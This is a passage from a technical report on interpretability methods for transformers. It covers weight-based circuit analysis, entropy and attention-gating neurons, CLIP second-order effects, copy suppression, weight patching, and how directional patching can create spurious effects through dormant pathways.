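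UNPACK also passes credit for the answer backwards. It divides a head's credit equally among its queries, keys and values, then divides each third among the earlier components that contributed to it. The equal split is an assumption, so the method can rank the components that feed a head's queries, but it can't show whether the queries mattered more than the keys. The table below shows how it ranked the heads from layer 1 onwards on 100 IOI prompts. Each group's rank is that of its highest-ranked head, and the last column shows how often the group appeared.

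| Receiving heads | Input | Sending heads | Median rank | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Queries | S-inhibition | 1 | 100% |
| Name movers | Keys | S-inhibition | 10 | 48% |
| S-inhibition | Values | Duplicate-token | 1 | 95% |
| S-inhibition | Values | Induction | 2 | 96% |
| Induction | Keys | Previous-token | 3 | 98% |

These results agree with path patching, including the difference between the name movers' queries and keys. The last row shows a connection that singular directions had missed.

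Layer 0 is the exception, because its heads take many of the top places when the ranking includes them, whether or not they belong to the circuit. To test whether this credit was related to the task, Chen, Plaat and van Stein repeated the analysis on control prompts with three different names. The table shows four earlier heads' shares of the credit passed back from the S-inhibition heads.

| Head | Published role | IOI prompts | Control prompts |
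|---|---|---|---|
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| L5H5 | Induction | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| L0H1 | Duplicate-token | 10.8% | 14.7% |
| L0H11 | None | 13.9% | 14.4% |

L3H0 and L5H5 lose almost all their credit when the prompt has no repeated name, while the two layer-0 heads keep theirs. The researchers compare the layer-0 components to a constant bias that contributes to every prompt. Such a head can still be relevant, since path patching places L0H1 in the circuit. L0H1's task-specific contribution is probably small compared with what it writes on any prompt, and only comparing prompts can separate the two. UNPACK calculates its scores from a single run, but interpreting them may still require a matched prompt like the ones used for patching.

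Fixing the selections also gives up some of the advantage of using weights, because a consumer that is switched off on the chosen prompt receives almost no credit, even if its weights would let it read the component on another prompt.

### What the weights leave open

LayerNorm lets components interact even if their directions don't overlap. Suppose for simplicity that it divides the stream by its length. With a stream of (0, 4), the consumer that reads along (0, 1) receives 4/4 = 1. If another component adds (3, 0), the length rises to 5 and the consumer receives only 4/5 = 0.8, although it has zero overlap with the new vector. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) analyses this kind of interference. In models trained to do addition, artificially changing the lengths of the vectors entering attention by up to about 10% made attention switch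 to a different token in about 1% of cases. The effect was usually harmless there, but weights alone can't show when it matters.

The weights also don't show where a softmax or a neuron is in its range on a given prompt. If a component adds 4 to a neuron's input, an input of −2 becomes 2 and the neuron switches on, while an input of −10 becomes −6 and the neuron stays off. The weights show that the neuron reads the component, but not whether the rest of its input ever comes close enough to the threshold for the component to switch it on.

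Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which encode position by rotating queries and keys, so the query-key matrix linking two tokens varies with the distance between them. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread notes that attention scores in such models depend on positional information that isn't in the residual stream. Merullo and colleagues could not calculate clean query and key scores for these models. ACC++ avoids the problem by rotating the token vectors instead, but this requires the token positions from a particular prompt.

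A strong connection in the weights may also never carry a signal. The composition score counts every direction a head could read, including those where no text produces an activation. If a head writes along (1, 0) only when it reads a direction that no natural input contains, its overlap of 0.8 with a later consumer carries no signal on natural inputs. A low score rules out only a strong direct connection, since an MLP between the two heads can read the first head's output and pass it on in a direction that the second head reads.

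## Combine weight analysis with patching

A connection in the weights may never carry a signal, so an experimenter can use a patch to test whether it does.

### The joint procedure

1. List the possible consumers. Take the vector $v$ that the component writes, compute its overlap with the input weights of every later component, and keep the ones well above the random baseline.
2. Predict the route and the sign. For a neuron, multiply the overlap by the neuron's slope at its current input and by the effect of its output vector on the outcome. For a head, first work out whether $v$ enters through the query, key or value.
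3. Noise the component with the route open, then again with the route frozen. The first effect minus the second is what the route contributes.
4. Run a control of equal size. This can be a random vector as long as $v$, or a frozen neuron that is just as active but overlaps with $v$ no more than chance.

Suppose a component writes $v$ on the clean prompt and nothing on the corrupted one. A later neuron stays in its active range, where $v$ adds 2 to its activation, and each unit of activation lowers the logit difference by 0.4. The route through this neuron should then contribute −0.8 to the noising effect. If the ordinary noising effect is 0.5, freezing the neuron should raise it to 1.3. If freezing an equally active neuron whose weights overlap with $v$ only by chance also raises it by 0.8, we have not identified anything specific from the weights.

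The test can contradict the prediction in either direction:

| Overlap in the weights | Freezing the route | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Changes the score | The consumer uses the signal on these prompts |
| High | No change | The consumer is switched off here, or the signal never takes that direction |
| Chance | Changes the score | The signal passes through another component first, or acts through LayerNorm |
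| Chance | No change | No sign of this route on these prompts |

### Entropy neurons act through the final LayerNorm

The simplest case is a neuron in the last layer, because only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding come after it. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes one such neuron, L23.945 (layer 23, neuron 945), in a retrained copy of GPT-2 medium. Its weight norm was the 15th largest in the model, yet its output hardly affected the logits. This is odd because training penalised large weights, so a neuron that has them is probably useful.

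If the unembedding barely reads the neuron, the neuron's effect must come through the LayerNorm's divisor. A vector that the unembedding doesn't read can still lengthen the stream and so shrink the logit difference, even though the projection formula gives it a direct effect of zero, as in the earlier example with a stream of (0, 4).

Gurnee and colleagues fixed the activation of L23.945 at increasingly large values. The divisor grew sharply, and so did the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how spread out they are. The rank of the correct token hardly changed. They called L23.945 an entropy neuron. Another neuron, L22.2882, writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.886) and had the opposite effect on the divisor and the entropy.

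In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) decomposed GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix into singular directions and found that the singular values drop to almost zero around the 755th of 768. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into the last dozen or so directions.

To test the predicted route, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured the absolute change in the model's loss on 25,600 tokens of web text. They did this once while recomputing the divisor and once while freezing it. Freezing made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction.

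Entropy neurons have unusually large norms, and any large vector can change LayerNorm's divisor, so the random neurons are not a matched control. A stricter comparison would use neurons with equally large norms that write in other directions. Still, across the whole last layer, the neurons with the largest share of their output in the unread directions also had the largest share of their effect through LayerNorm. Stolfo and colleagues found a similar group in Llama 2 7B and broadly consistent results in five other models.

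Measuring absolute change matters here because an entropy neuron's effects on different prompts could cancel, leaving a signed average near zero. An entropy neuron shrinks the gap between the leading token and the rest, whichever token leads. For example, neuron L11.2378 in GPT-2 small slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents a large loss when the model is confidently wrong.

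Stolfo and colleagues also traced what drives L11.2378. They gave GPT-2 sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat, during which the model becomes very confident. When they capped the neuron at its average activation from the first half, the entropy of the predictions in the second half fell by up to 70%. They then ablated individual induction heads by forcing them to attend only to the first token of the text. Ablating L5H1 clearly lowered the neuron's activation. Ablating L5H5 or L6H9 alone made little difference, but ablating either one together with L5H1 lowered the activation further, almost to its level before the repeat. As in the redundant toy case, single ablations understate what L5H5 and L6H9 can contribute.

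Even for a last-layer neuron, we can infer the wrong sign from the weights. Stolfo and colleagues identified other neurons that raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. One of them, L23.417 in Pythia-410M, lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This moves the model's predictions closer to the overall frequencies of tokens in text, not further away as we might expect, because the model tends to overpredict common tokens. The prediction in step 2 therefore needs some knowledge of what the rest of the model outputs.

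### Neurons that turn a head up or down

An attention head's attention weights sum to one, so attending more to a position that supplies almost nothing reduces the head's output. In many heads, this position is the first token. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the median head of their GPT-2 medium, the vectors supplied by other tokens were on average 19.4 times as long as the one supplied by the first token. If a head's attention to the first token rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the attention left for other tokens falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the head's output shrinks to roughly a fifth of its previous size.

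A neuron can control this by writing into the head's query. The first token is a fixed marker, so its key $k_{\text{first}}$ is the same on every prompt, and the weights alone give a score for every pair of a neuron and a later head:

$$\text{score} = w_{\text{out}}^{\top} W_Q^{\top} k_{\text{first}}.$$

Here $w_{\text{out}}$ is the neuron's output vector, scaled to length 1, and $W_Q$ is the matrix that produces the head's query. A positive score predicts that activating the neuron increases attention to the first token and so reduces the head's output, while a negative score predicts the reverse. Gurnee and colleagues used random directions as the baseline for these scores.

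Gurnee and colleagues then tested L4.3594, the layer 4 neuron with the highest score for L5H0. They removed the neuron's contribution to the input of L5H0 at the current position and left every other path unchanged. Where the neuron had been active, the head attended less to the first token and the head's output grew, as predicted. They report five more examples of neurons that raise or lower a head's output.

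The score leaves out the other keys, even though attention depends on how the first token compares with them. It also scales every neuron's output vector to the same length, which makes directions comparable but ignores how strongly each neuron normally fires. The test measures only the length of the head's output, so it doesn't show how much the neuron matters for the model's predictions.

These neurons resemble the gate in the toy example. If L4.3594 keeps L5H0 turned down on both prompts, an earlier component that L5H0 could read will have almost no effect through that head. The experimenter can use the weights to identify the neuron, and texts on which it is inactive are good candidates for a new prompt pair.

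### Second-order effects in CLIP

CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. It turns images and text into vectors in a shared space, and classifies an image by finding the class description whose vector is most similar to the image's. The image encoder is a transformer that splits the picture into patches. An extra position, the class token, collects information from the patches. The encoder's output is the class token's final vector multiplied by a projection matrix $P$.

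The direct effects of CLIP's MLP layers are almost constant across images, so projecting a neuron's output onto the answer shows very little. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore calculated what each neuron contributes through the values of later attention heads. They call this its second-order effect. For neuron $n$, it is

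$$\phi_n = \sum_{h}\sum_{i} \left(p_i\, a_i^{h}\right)\left(P\, W_{OV}^{h}\, w_n\right).$$

The sum runs over every head $h$ in a later layer and every position $i$. The first bracket depends on the image, where $p_i$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$ and $a_i^h$ is the attention from the class token to that position. The second bracket depends only on the weights and maps the neuron's output vector $w_n$ through the head's output-value matrix into the output space.

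Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on one patch and 0 elsewhere. One later head gives that patch an attention weight of 0.4, and its weights map $w_n$ to 0.5 along some output direction, so it contributes $3 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. A second head gives the patch an attention weight of 0.1, and its weights map $w_n$ to −1 along the same direction, so it contributes $3 \times 0.1 \times (-1) = -0.3$. The neuron's second-order effect along that direction is the sum, 0.3.

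To see whether these contributions matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced them with their averages over about 5,000 images, for all neurons of a layer at once. In a 12-layer version of CLIP, this did the most damage in layers 8 to 10. They compared it with an ordinary ablation, in which they set the neurons to their average activations and let everything later recompute:

| What they averaged in layer 9 | Accuracy on ImageNet | Variance along one direction |
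|---|---|---|
| Second-order effects | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Neuron activations, with later layers free to react | 52.3% | 11.0% |

Gandelsman and colleagues call the second measurement the indirect effect, but in this report's terms it is a total effect. They attribute the smaller damage it finds to self-repair. That is plausible, but the two ablations differ in other ways. The first removes only what flows through the heads' values and holds the attention weights fixed. The second also changes queries, keys and later MLPs. The gap shows that these other responses, on balance, offset much of the loss, but it doesn't show which components are responsible.

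The last column shows how much of the variation in a neuron's effect across images lies along a single direction. This share is much higher for the second-order effects, which makes them easier to describe. Each neuron's effect is large on fewer than 2% of images. On all other images, replacing the effect with its average barely changes the accuracy, so a patching experiment on a few random images would miss most of what a neuron does.

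The direction in output space also predicts behaviour on new images, because CLIP also maps texts into that space. Gandelsman and colleagues described each neuron by the words nearest to its direction and found that one neuron could serve unrelated concepts, such as yachts and convertible cars. They used such overlaps to generate images meant to fool the classifier. For dogs versus deer, an average of 22.7 out of 100 images fooled the classifier, compared with 6.3 using directions from the ordinary ablation and 0.3 using random neurons. The success rate was lower for the other four pairs of classes, at 5.3 to 8.0 out of 100, but still above every comparison.

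The formula covers only the value route. Because it holds $a_i^h$ fixed, it would capture little of the effect that a neuron like L4.3594 has by strengthening or weakening a head. It also omits the effects of neurons on other neurons in later layers.

### Copy suppression: from one head's weights to its role

L10H7 is the negative name mover that responds most to the loss of the name movers in the IOI circuit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains that on ordinary text, when earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, L10H7 attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the token's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers predict another "love", and the head suppresses it, which leaves more probability for "war".

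McDougall and colleagues worked out both parts of this account from the weights. They used the first MLP's output for each token in place of the raw embedding, treating that output as the token's effective embedding.

For the output-value matrix, they assumed that the head attends to a single token and calculated the effect on every logit. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most, and for 98.86% it was among the lowest 5%.

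For the query-key matrix, McDougall and colleagues used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a residual stream that strongly predicts that token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best-matching key was that of the same token. The match was much weaker when they used the effective embedding on both sides, so the head responds more to the prediction of a token than to its presence at the current position. This comparison matters because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that merely matches similar vectors could also produce the first result.

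These weight calculations assume pure inputs that a real residual stream doesn't provide, so McDougall and colleagues also tested the head on real text. In 78.24% of cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. They also measured the head's effect on the loss along different routes and found that most of it goes directly to the output, so an account of the direct route can cover most of what the head does.

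Their main test keeps only the part of the head that the account explains:

1. Split the head's output into the vectors it copies from each earlier token.
2. Keep the vectors from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly at that point, and replace the others with averages.
3. Project each remaining vector onto the unembedding direction of its own token, and keep it only if it lowers that token's score.
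4. Measure how far the model's predictions move, and compare this with the movement when the head's whole direct contribution is an average.

The last comparison gives the share of the head's effect that the account explains:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{reduced head}}}{D_{\text{no head}}},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model's predictions. If removing the head moves the predictions by 0.100 and reducing it moves them by 0.023, the account explains 77%. The measured value was 76.9%, and it rose to 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head matters most. Step 2 alone preserved 95.2% of the effect and step 3 alone 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part lies in what the head writes.

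However, the evidence for what the head reads depends less on the weights. Step 2 picks tokens based on the model's intermediate predictions. A stricter version that restricted the head's queries to unembedding directions preserved less of the effect. The account also doesn't predict exactly when the head will suppress a token or how strongly.

For IOI, copy suppression lets us predict before patching that the route from a name mover through L10H7 is negative. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers, L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of the total rise in later heads' direct contributions. In the dose experiments, these two heads' share would be about 70% if the gains of the ten heads were additive, but those experiments measured total effects and varied only two name movers.

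McDougall and colleagues also found that the unembedding direction in the residual stream has little effect on self-repair in IOI, so the later heads must respond partly to other signals from the name movers. A description of a head that is accurate on ordinary text can leave out the signal that matters most on one narrow task.

### How well weight alignment predicts a measured gain

The studies so far examine a few components in detail. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* tests whether weights can predict which of 81 later directions will respond most when the core neurons change. For each direction, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between a core neuron's output vector and the weights through which the direction reads the stream. They then compared its absolute value with those of 2,000 random readers in the same layer. The alignment score is the number of standard deviations by which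 the direction's value exceeds the random readers' average. For example, a similarity of 0.10 gives a score of 8 if the random readers average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01.

Across all 81 directions, the rank correlation between this score and the size of the measured gain was 0.73. It was 0.55 in Llama, 0.73 in Mistral, and about 0.82 in both Gemma and Qwen. For the IOI heads in GPT-2 small, the query composition score was used instead, and the correlation was again about 0.82. Ranking components by alignment is therefore a reasonable way to decide which to pin first.

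The score doesn't show whether a component will offset the signal or pass it on. It is defined without a sign, and adding one would not be simple. In these four models, a neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the residual stream, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function. Raising one factor can raise or lower the product, depending on the sign of the other, which can vary between prompts. The score also covers only what a component reads as a value or a neuron input, so it misses changes in attention.

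Alignment correlates about as well with the size of a direction's ordinary effect in the intact model (0.68 to 0.86 within models) as it does with the gain. The gain and the ordinary effect overlap partly by construction, because a direction's effect at the clean dose includes the gain. Refitting the gains without the clean run still gave correlations of 0.43 to 0.83, but the two quantities remain hard to separate. A direction may align with the core and matter for the verdict simply because both deal with truth and falsity.

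A control shows that alignment alone is not enough to establish that a direction reads the core neurons. The researchers scored 16 directions that cannot read the core because they are not in a later layer, and some had very high scores, up to 14 in Qwen. The activations of all 16 stayed exactly the same, as the architecture guarantees, and 13 had smaller gains than the trend for later directions predicts. One of the other three, in Qwen, had a larger gain than predicted even though it can't read the core, much like the layer 8 head in the IOI dose experiments.

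### Weight Patching: swap parameters instead of activations

A component can score high in activation patching because it produces a signal or because it passes on a signal from an earlier component. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by comparing a base model with a further-trained version of it. They give both models the same input, then copy one component's weights from the trained version into the base model. If the component only passes on a signal, copying its weights doesn't add that signal to the base model, because the earlier components that would produce it still have their base weights.

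Suppose component B copies component A's output, and the outcome is B's output. In the base model, A writes 0. Further training changes A's weights so that it writes 1, but leaves B's weights the same.

| Component | Copy its activation into the base model | Copy its weights into the base model |
|---|---|---|
| A, which produces the signal | 1 | 1 |
| B, which passes it on | 1 | 0 |

Sun and colleagues applied this to instruction following, mainly in Llama-3.2-3B and its instruction-tuned version. An instruction such as writing in capital letters affects the whole answer, so no single logit difference measures it well. Instead, they used a direction in the residual stream as the target. They computed it by averaging the difference between the tuned model's activations with and without the instruction, and chose the layer where adding this vector to the base model best restored the behaviour.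 The two models differ in their cosine similarity to that direction, and a component's score is the share of this gap that patching its weights or activation closes.

On the capital-letters task, copying activations mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the top heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. The early neurons did better on both tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that the neurons supply the signal and the heads gather and route it. The neurons also acted as a group, since no single neuron accounted for the behaviour but ablating a fairly small set caused it to collapse suddenly.

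As a further check, they traced the suppliers of the 20 heads with the highest activation scores. On average over six tasks, 34% to 37% of the neurons traced from a head also ranked high under weight patching, depending on the model. For the best-matching head, the overlap was 54% to 57%. This supports the proposed connection, but the two rankings would tend to agree anyway, because the tracing score also multiplies each weight's change during training by a gradient tied to the same target direction.

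The method can mislead in several ways:

- It shows only what changed between the two models. If the base model already computes part of the signal, the components responsible can score zero, because their weights are almost the same in both.
- Two components may have changed together. If training taught A to write in a new direction and B to read it, copying either one's weights has no effect and only copying both does.
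- For attention heads, Sun and colleagues copied only the query and output weights, because several heads in these models can share keys and values. A change in the keys or values therefore doesn't show up.
- The target direction has to work. They studied six tasks from a larger benchmark because the directions for the others were too weak.

Estimating patching effects to save time adds another source of error. Copying every neuron's weights one at a time took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for a 13-billion-parameter one. A gradient estimate took under half a minute for either, but its top 1,000 neurons overlapped with those in the exact ranking by 80% in the smaller model and only 49% in the larger one. For large models, the estimate is best used to choose candidates for exact patching.

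Sun and colleagues copied the top 5% of heads and neurons from each ranking into base models. Both sets restored much of the instruction following, and the set chosen by weight patching restored more. Because the test transplants weights, it favours a ranking built from weight transplants. It shows which parameters are useful to copy, but a head can be essential to the running model even if its own weights hardly changed.

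## Check that the patch did not create the effect

The tests so far check whether a patching score understates a component's effect. A score can also overstate the effect, if the patch creates an activation that the model never produces on its own and later components respond to it. This risk is greatest when an experimenter patches a single direction within a component and leaves the rest of its activation unchanged.

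### How a patch opens a dormant pathway

Let $h$ and $h'$ be a component's clean and corrupted activations, $\delta = h' - h$ the difference between them, and $v$ a vector of length 1. Noising the component along $v$ gives

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot \delta)\, v.$$

The patch takes the difference between the two activations along $v$ and adds it to the clean activation. It leaves all directions orthogonal to $v$ unchanged.

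Experimenters often learn $v$. The standard method, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to find the direction whose patch best produces the other prompt's answer. DAS optimizes the patch's effect on the output, regardless of how the patch produces it.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can have an effect even if the model doesn't use $v$. For the patch to have an effect, the two activations must differ along $v$ and a consumer must read along $v$. But $v$ can meet these conditions by combining two unrelated parts, a disconnected part that differs between the prompts but that no consumer reads, and a dormant part that has the same value on both prompts but that consumers would respond to if it changed.

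Suppose the activation consists of two numbers, (4, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 0) on the corrupted one, and the outcome is $Y = 5 + 2h_2$. The first number is disconnected and the second is dormant. Patching along their sum, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, works as follows:

1. The activations differ by $\delta = (-4, 0)$, so the difference along $v$ is $-4/\sqrt{2}$. All of it comes from the disconnected number.
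2. The patch adds this amount along $v$, which lowers both numbers by 2.
3. The second number is now −2, a value it has on neither prompt. The consumer reads it, and $Y$ falls from 5 to 1.

| What we noise | Patched activation | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The first number | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The second number | (4, 0) | 0 |
| The direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (2, −2) | 4 |
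| The direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (2, 2) | −4 |

The last two effects cancel because the two patches together make up the patch of the whole activation. An equal mixture of the two parts gives the largest effect, as Makelov and colleagues prove for such pairs in general.

### Split the direction with the output matrix

MLP layers contain many such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so it discards at least 2,304 dimensions of their activations. When one component sends a signal to a later one through the residual stream, the MLPs between them also read it, and their neurons can vary with it in the discarded dimensions. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect that probably every MLP between two communicating components contains an effective mixture.

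The same matrix provides a test. We can write $v = n + r$, where $n$ is the part that $W_{\text{out}}$ discards and $r$ the part that it passes on. The patch then changes the MLP's output by

$$(v \cdot \delta)\, W_{\text{out}} v = (n \cdot \delta)\, W_{\text{out}} r + (r \cdot \delta)\, W_{\text{out}} r.$$

The first term is suspicious because a difference in the discarded part changes the part that consumers read. Patching along $r$ alone, rescaled to length 1, removes this term. If the effect then mostly disappears, it depended on the discarded part. Patching along $n$ alone can't have any effect.

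Makelov and colleagues applied this test to the position signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. They used DAS to learn one direction in the activations of MLP 8's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last word. Then they patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names. They tested both directions on names, objects and sentence templates not used in training.

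| What they patched | Average drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8, all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP 8, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP 8, only the part passed on | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP 8, only the part discarded | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, only the part the name movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

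A drop above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. Patching the MLP direction removes almost half of the logit difference, although patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. Without its discarded part, the direction loses most of its effect. The activations also fit the explanation, since the discarded part separates the two name orders much better than the part passed on.

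The pattern was stronger for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Patching a learned direction in an MLP could change the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". The change disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the discarded part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP layer barely changed the logits of the two answers.

Dormant pathways may also explain why ROME, a method that overwrites a fact by making a small change to one MLP's output matrix, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention along one direction can often approximate a ROME edit. When they removed the discarded part of that direction, the intervention's score for installing the new fact fell below 0.001 in every case, on a scale where 1 is complete success. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stores a fact.

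### When patching a direction is sound

Makelov and colleagues still regard directional patching as sound when the direction differs clearly between the prompts and matches what the consumers read, without relying on a large disconnected part. Their residual-stream direction meets these conditions. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects the name movers' attention, and the S-inhibition heads write to it. Removing the part of it that the name movers' queries don't read hardly weakens the patch's effect.

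They also consider patching the residual stream generally safer than patching an MLP. Every earlier signal at the patched position must pass through the stream, whereas a signal that an MLP's neurons read also continues past them along the stream.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to calling these effects illusions and regards them as facts about how the network represents information. Natural activations vary in directions that the next matrix discards, so a direction that faithfully represents a variable can also have a part that the matrix discards.

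To show that the test can reject a sound direction, they use a small network from the original paper. Its hidden layer is $(x, 0, x)$ and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so it copies its input. The third unit carries the signal, and patching it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives 5. In their calculation, patching only the part of that unit's direction that is passed on gives 1.8, but they did not scale that part to length 1. With that scaling, the patch gives 5 and the direction passes the test.

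But the dormant mixture $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ passes too, because in a network with a single output every direction has the same passed-on part. So the split can't distinguish a sound direction from a dormant mixture in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles. The MLP 8 result is more informative because patching the whole layer doesn't move the answer towards the wrong name.

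Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They interpret flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any relevant structure, and point out that a large percentage drop can be trivial when the model only slightly favors one answer to begin with. But GPT-2 small favors one answer more than slightly on IOI, so a 46.7% drop is substantial for one component. Their objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so training may have found a direction that only produces the other prompt's answer.

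### Learned directions that outperform the whole state

A learned direction can also be misleading when the site does carry the signal. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares each learned direction with a patch of the whole residual-stream vector at the same site, which requires no training. If $w$ is the slope of the outcome with respect to the vector, then to a first approximation the direction $v$ contributes $(w \cdot v)(v \cdot \delta)$. The contributions from any full set of orthogonal directions add up to $w \cdot \delta$, the effect of the whole patch. One direction can have a larger effect than the whole patch only if the others together move the outcome back, as in the last two rows of the two-number example.

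The possible excess depends on the angle $\theta$ between $\delta$ and $w$. If all prompt pairs share the same $w$, the largest effect of a single direction relative to the whole patch is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

The ratio is 1 when the two point the same way and 1.5 at 60°. Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of 79.7° in the last vector before the output on tasks with two fixed answers. That angle allows a ratio of about 3.3.

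Patching that last vector has the same effect as changing the whole input, so any larger effect is an excess. DAS with its usual cross-entropy loss exceeded the whole-input effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, across fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the loss, to penalise any departure from the whole-input effect, the effect of DAS differed from it by a median of 3.0%. Most of the excess therefore comes from the training objective.

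This also applies to the direction that Makelov and colleagues validated in the residual stream. Patching it has an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole vector. The direction may well represent the position signal, but its larger effect isn't evidence that it isolates the signal more cleanly than the whole vector does.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 18,221 sites earlier in the network, across six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole vector at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 sites, DAS had an effect even though patching the whole vector showed no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. These sites resemble dormant pathways, but most of the effects were small. The median was 4% of the effect of changing the whole input.

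### What freezing attention tests

Much of the excess comes from changes in where later heads attend. Suppose a head's attention score depends on the patched vector through a direction $a$. The whole patch changes the score by $a \cdot \delta$, while the patch along $v$ changes it by $(a \cdot v)(v \cdot \delta)$. If the head doesn't read the difference between the prompts, $a \cdot \delta = 0$, but patching along a direction halfway between $a$ and $\delta$ still changes the score. The algebra is the same as in the two-number example, with an attention score as the outcome.

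To measure this route, Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run. Signals could still pass through the heads' values and the MLPs. Summed over all sites, whole-vector patching kept 90% of its effect. The learned directions lost 39% of their total effect and 58% of their excess over the whole-vector patch. At the 4,300 sites where whole-vector patching showed no effect, the learned directions lost 75% of theirs.

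Freezing attention therefore tests whether a patch works by changing what later heads copy or by changing where they attend. The table gives the effects of patching four sites in Qwen2.5-0.5B, as multiples of the effect of changing the whole input. The first three sites are in a movie review containing "sweet" and "cherished", and the last is in a different sentence.

| Site | Whole vector | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention frozen |
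|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Last vector before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | about 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

Freezing attention removes nearly all of the excess at "cherished" but none at the last vector, because no attention comes after that vector. At "very", most of the learned effect survives freezing even though patching the whole vector does almost nothing, so an effect can survive freezing without being genuine.

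An effect that disappears when attention is frozen isn't necessarily spurious, because freezing attention would also remove the S-inhibition heads' normal effect on the name movers. An experimenter should therefore freeze attention for the whole-vector patch as well. If only the learned-direction patch loses most of its effect, it is probably redirecting attention in a way that the natural difference between the prompts does not.

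### Activations outside the natural range

A dormant pathway is one example of a wider problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) found that several common interventions, including DAS, produce activations unlike those in normal runs. Even swapping a single coordinate between two natural activations can do this. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

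Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it does not affect later layers and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. Whether it is harmless also depends on the claim, because a change that does not affect the output can still mislead someone studying an intermediate layer.

They illustrate the pernicious case with three ReLU units whose sum is positive for class A and zero for class B. An experimenter adds the average difference between the two classes to each class B activation:

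| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first example, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second example, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the class, but the first does so only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. This difference is not visible in the output alone.

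An obvious precaution is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this precaution in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all test prompts, and switching them off showed which patches depended on them.

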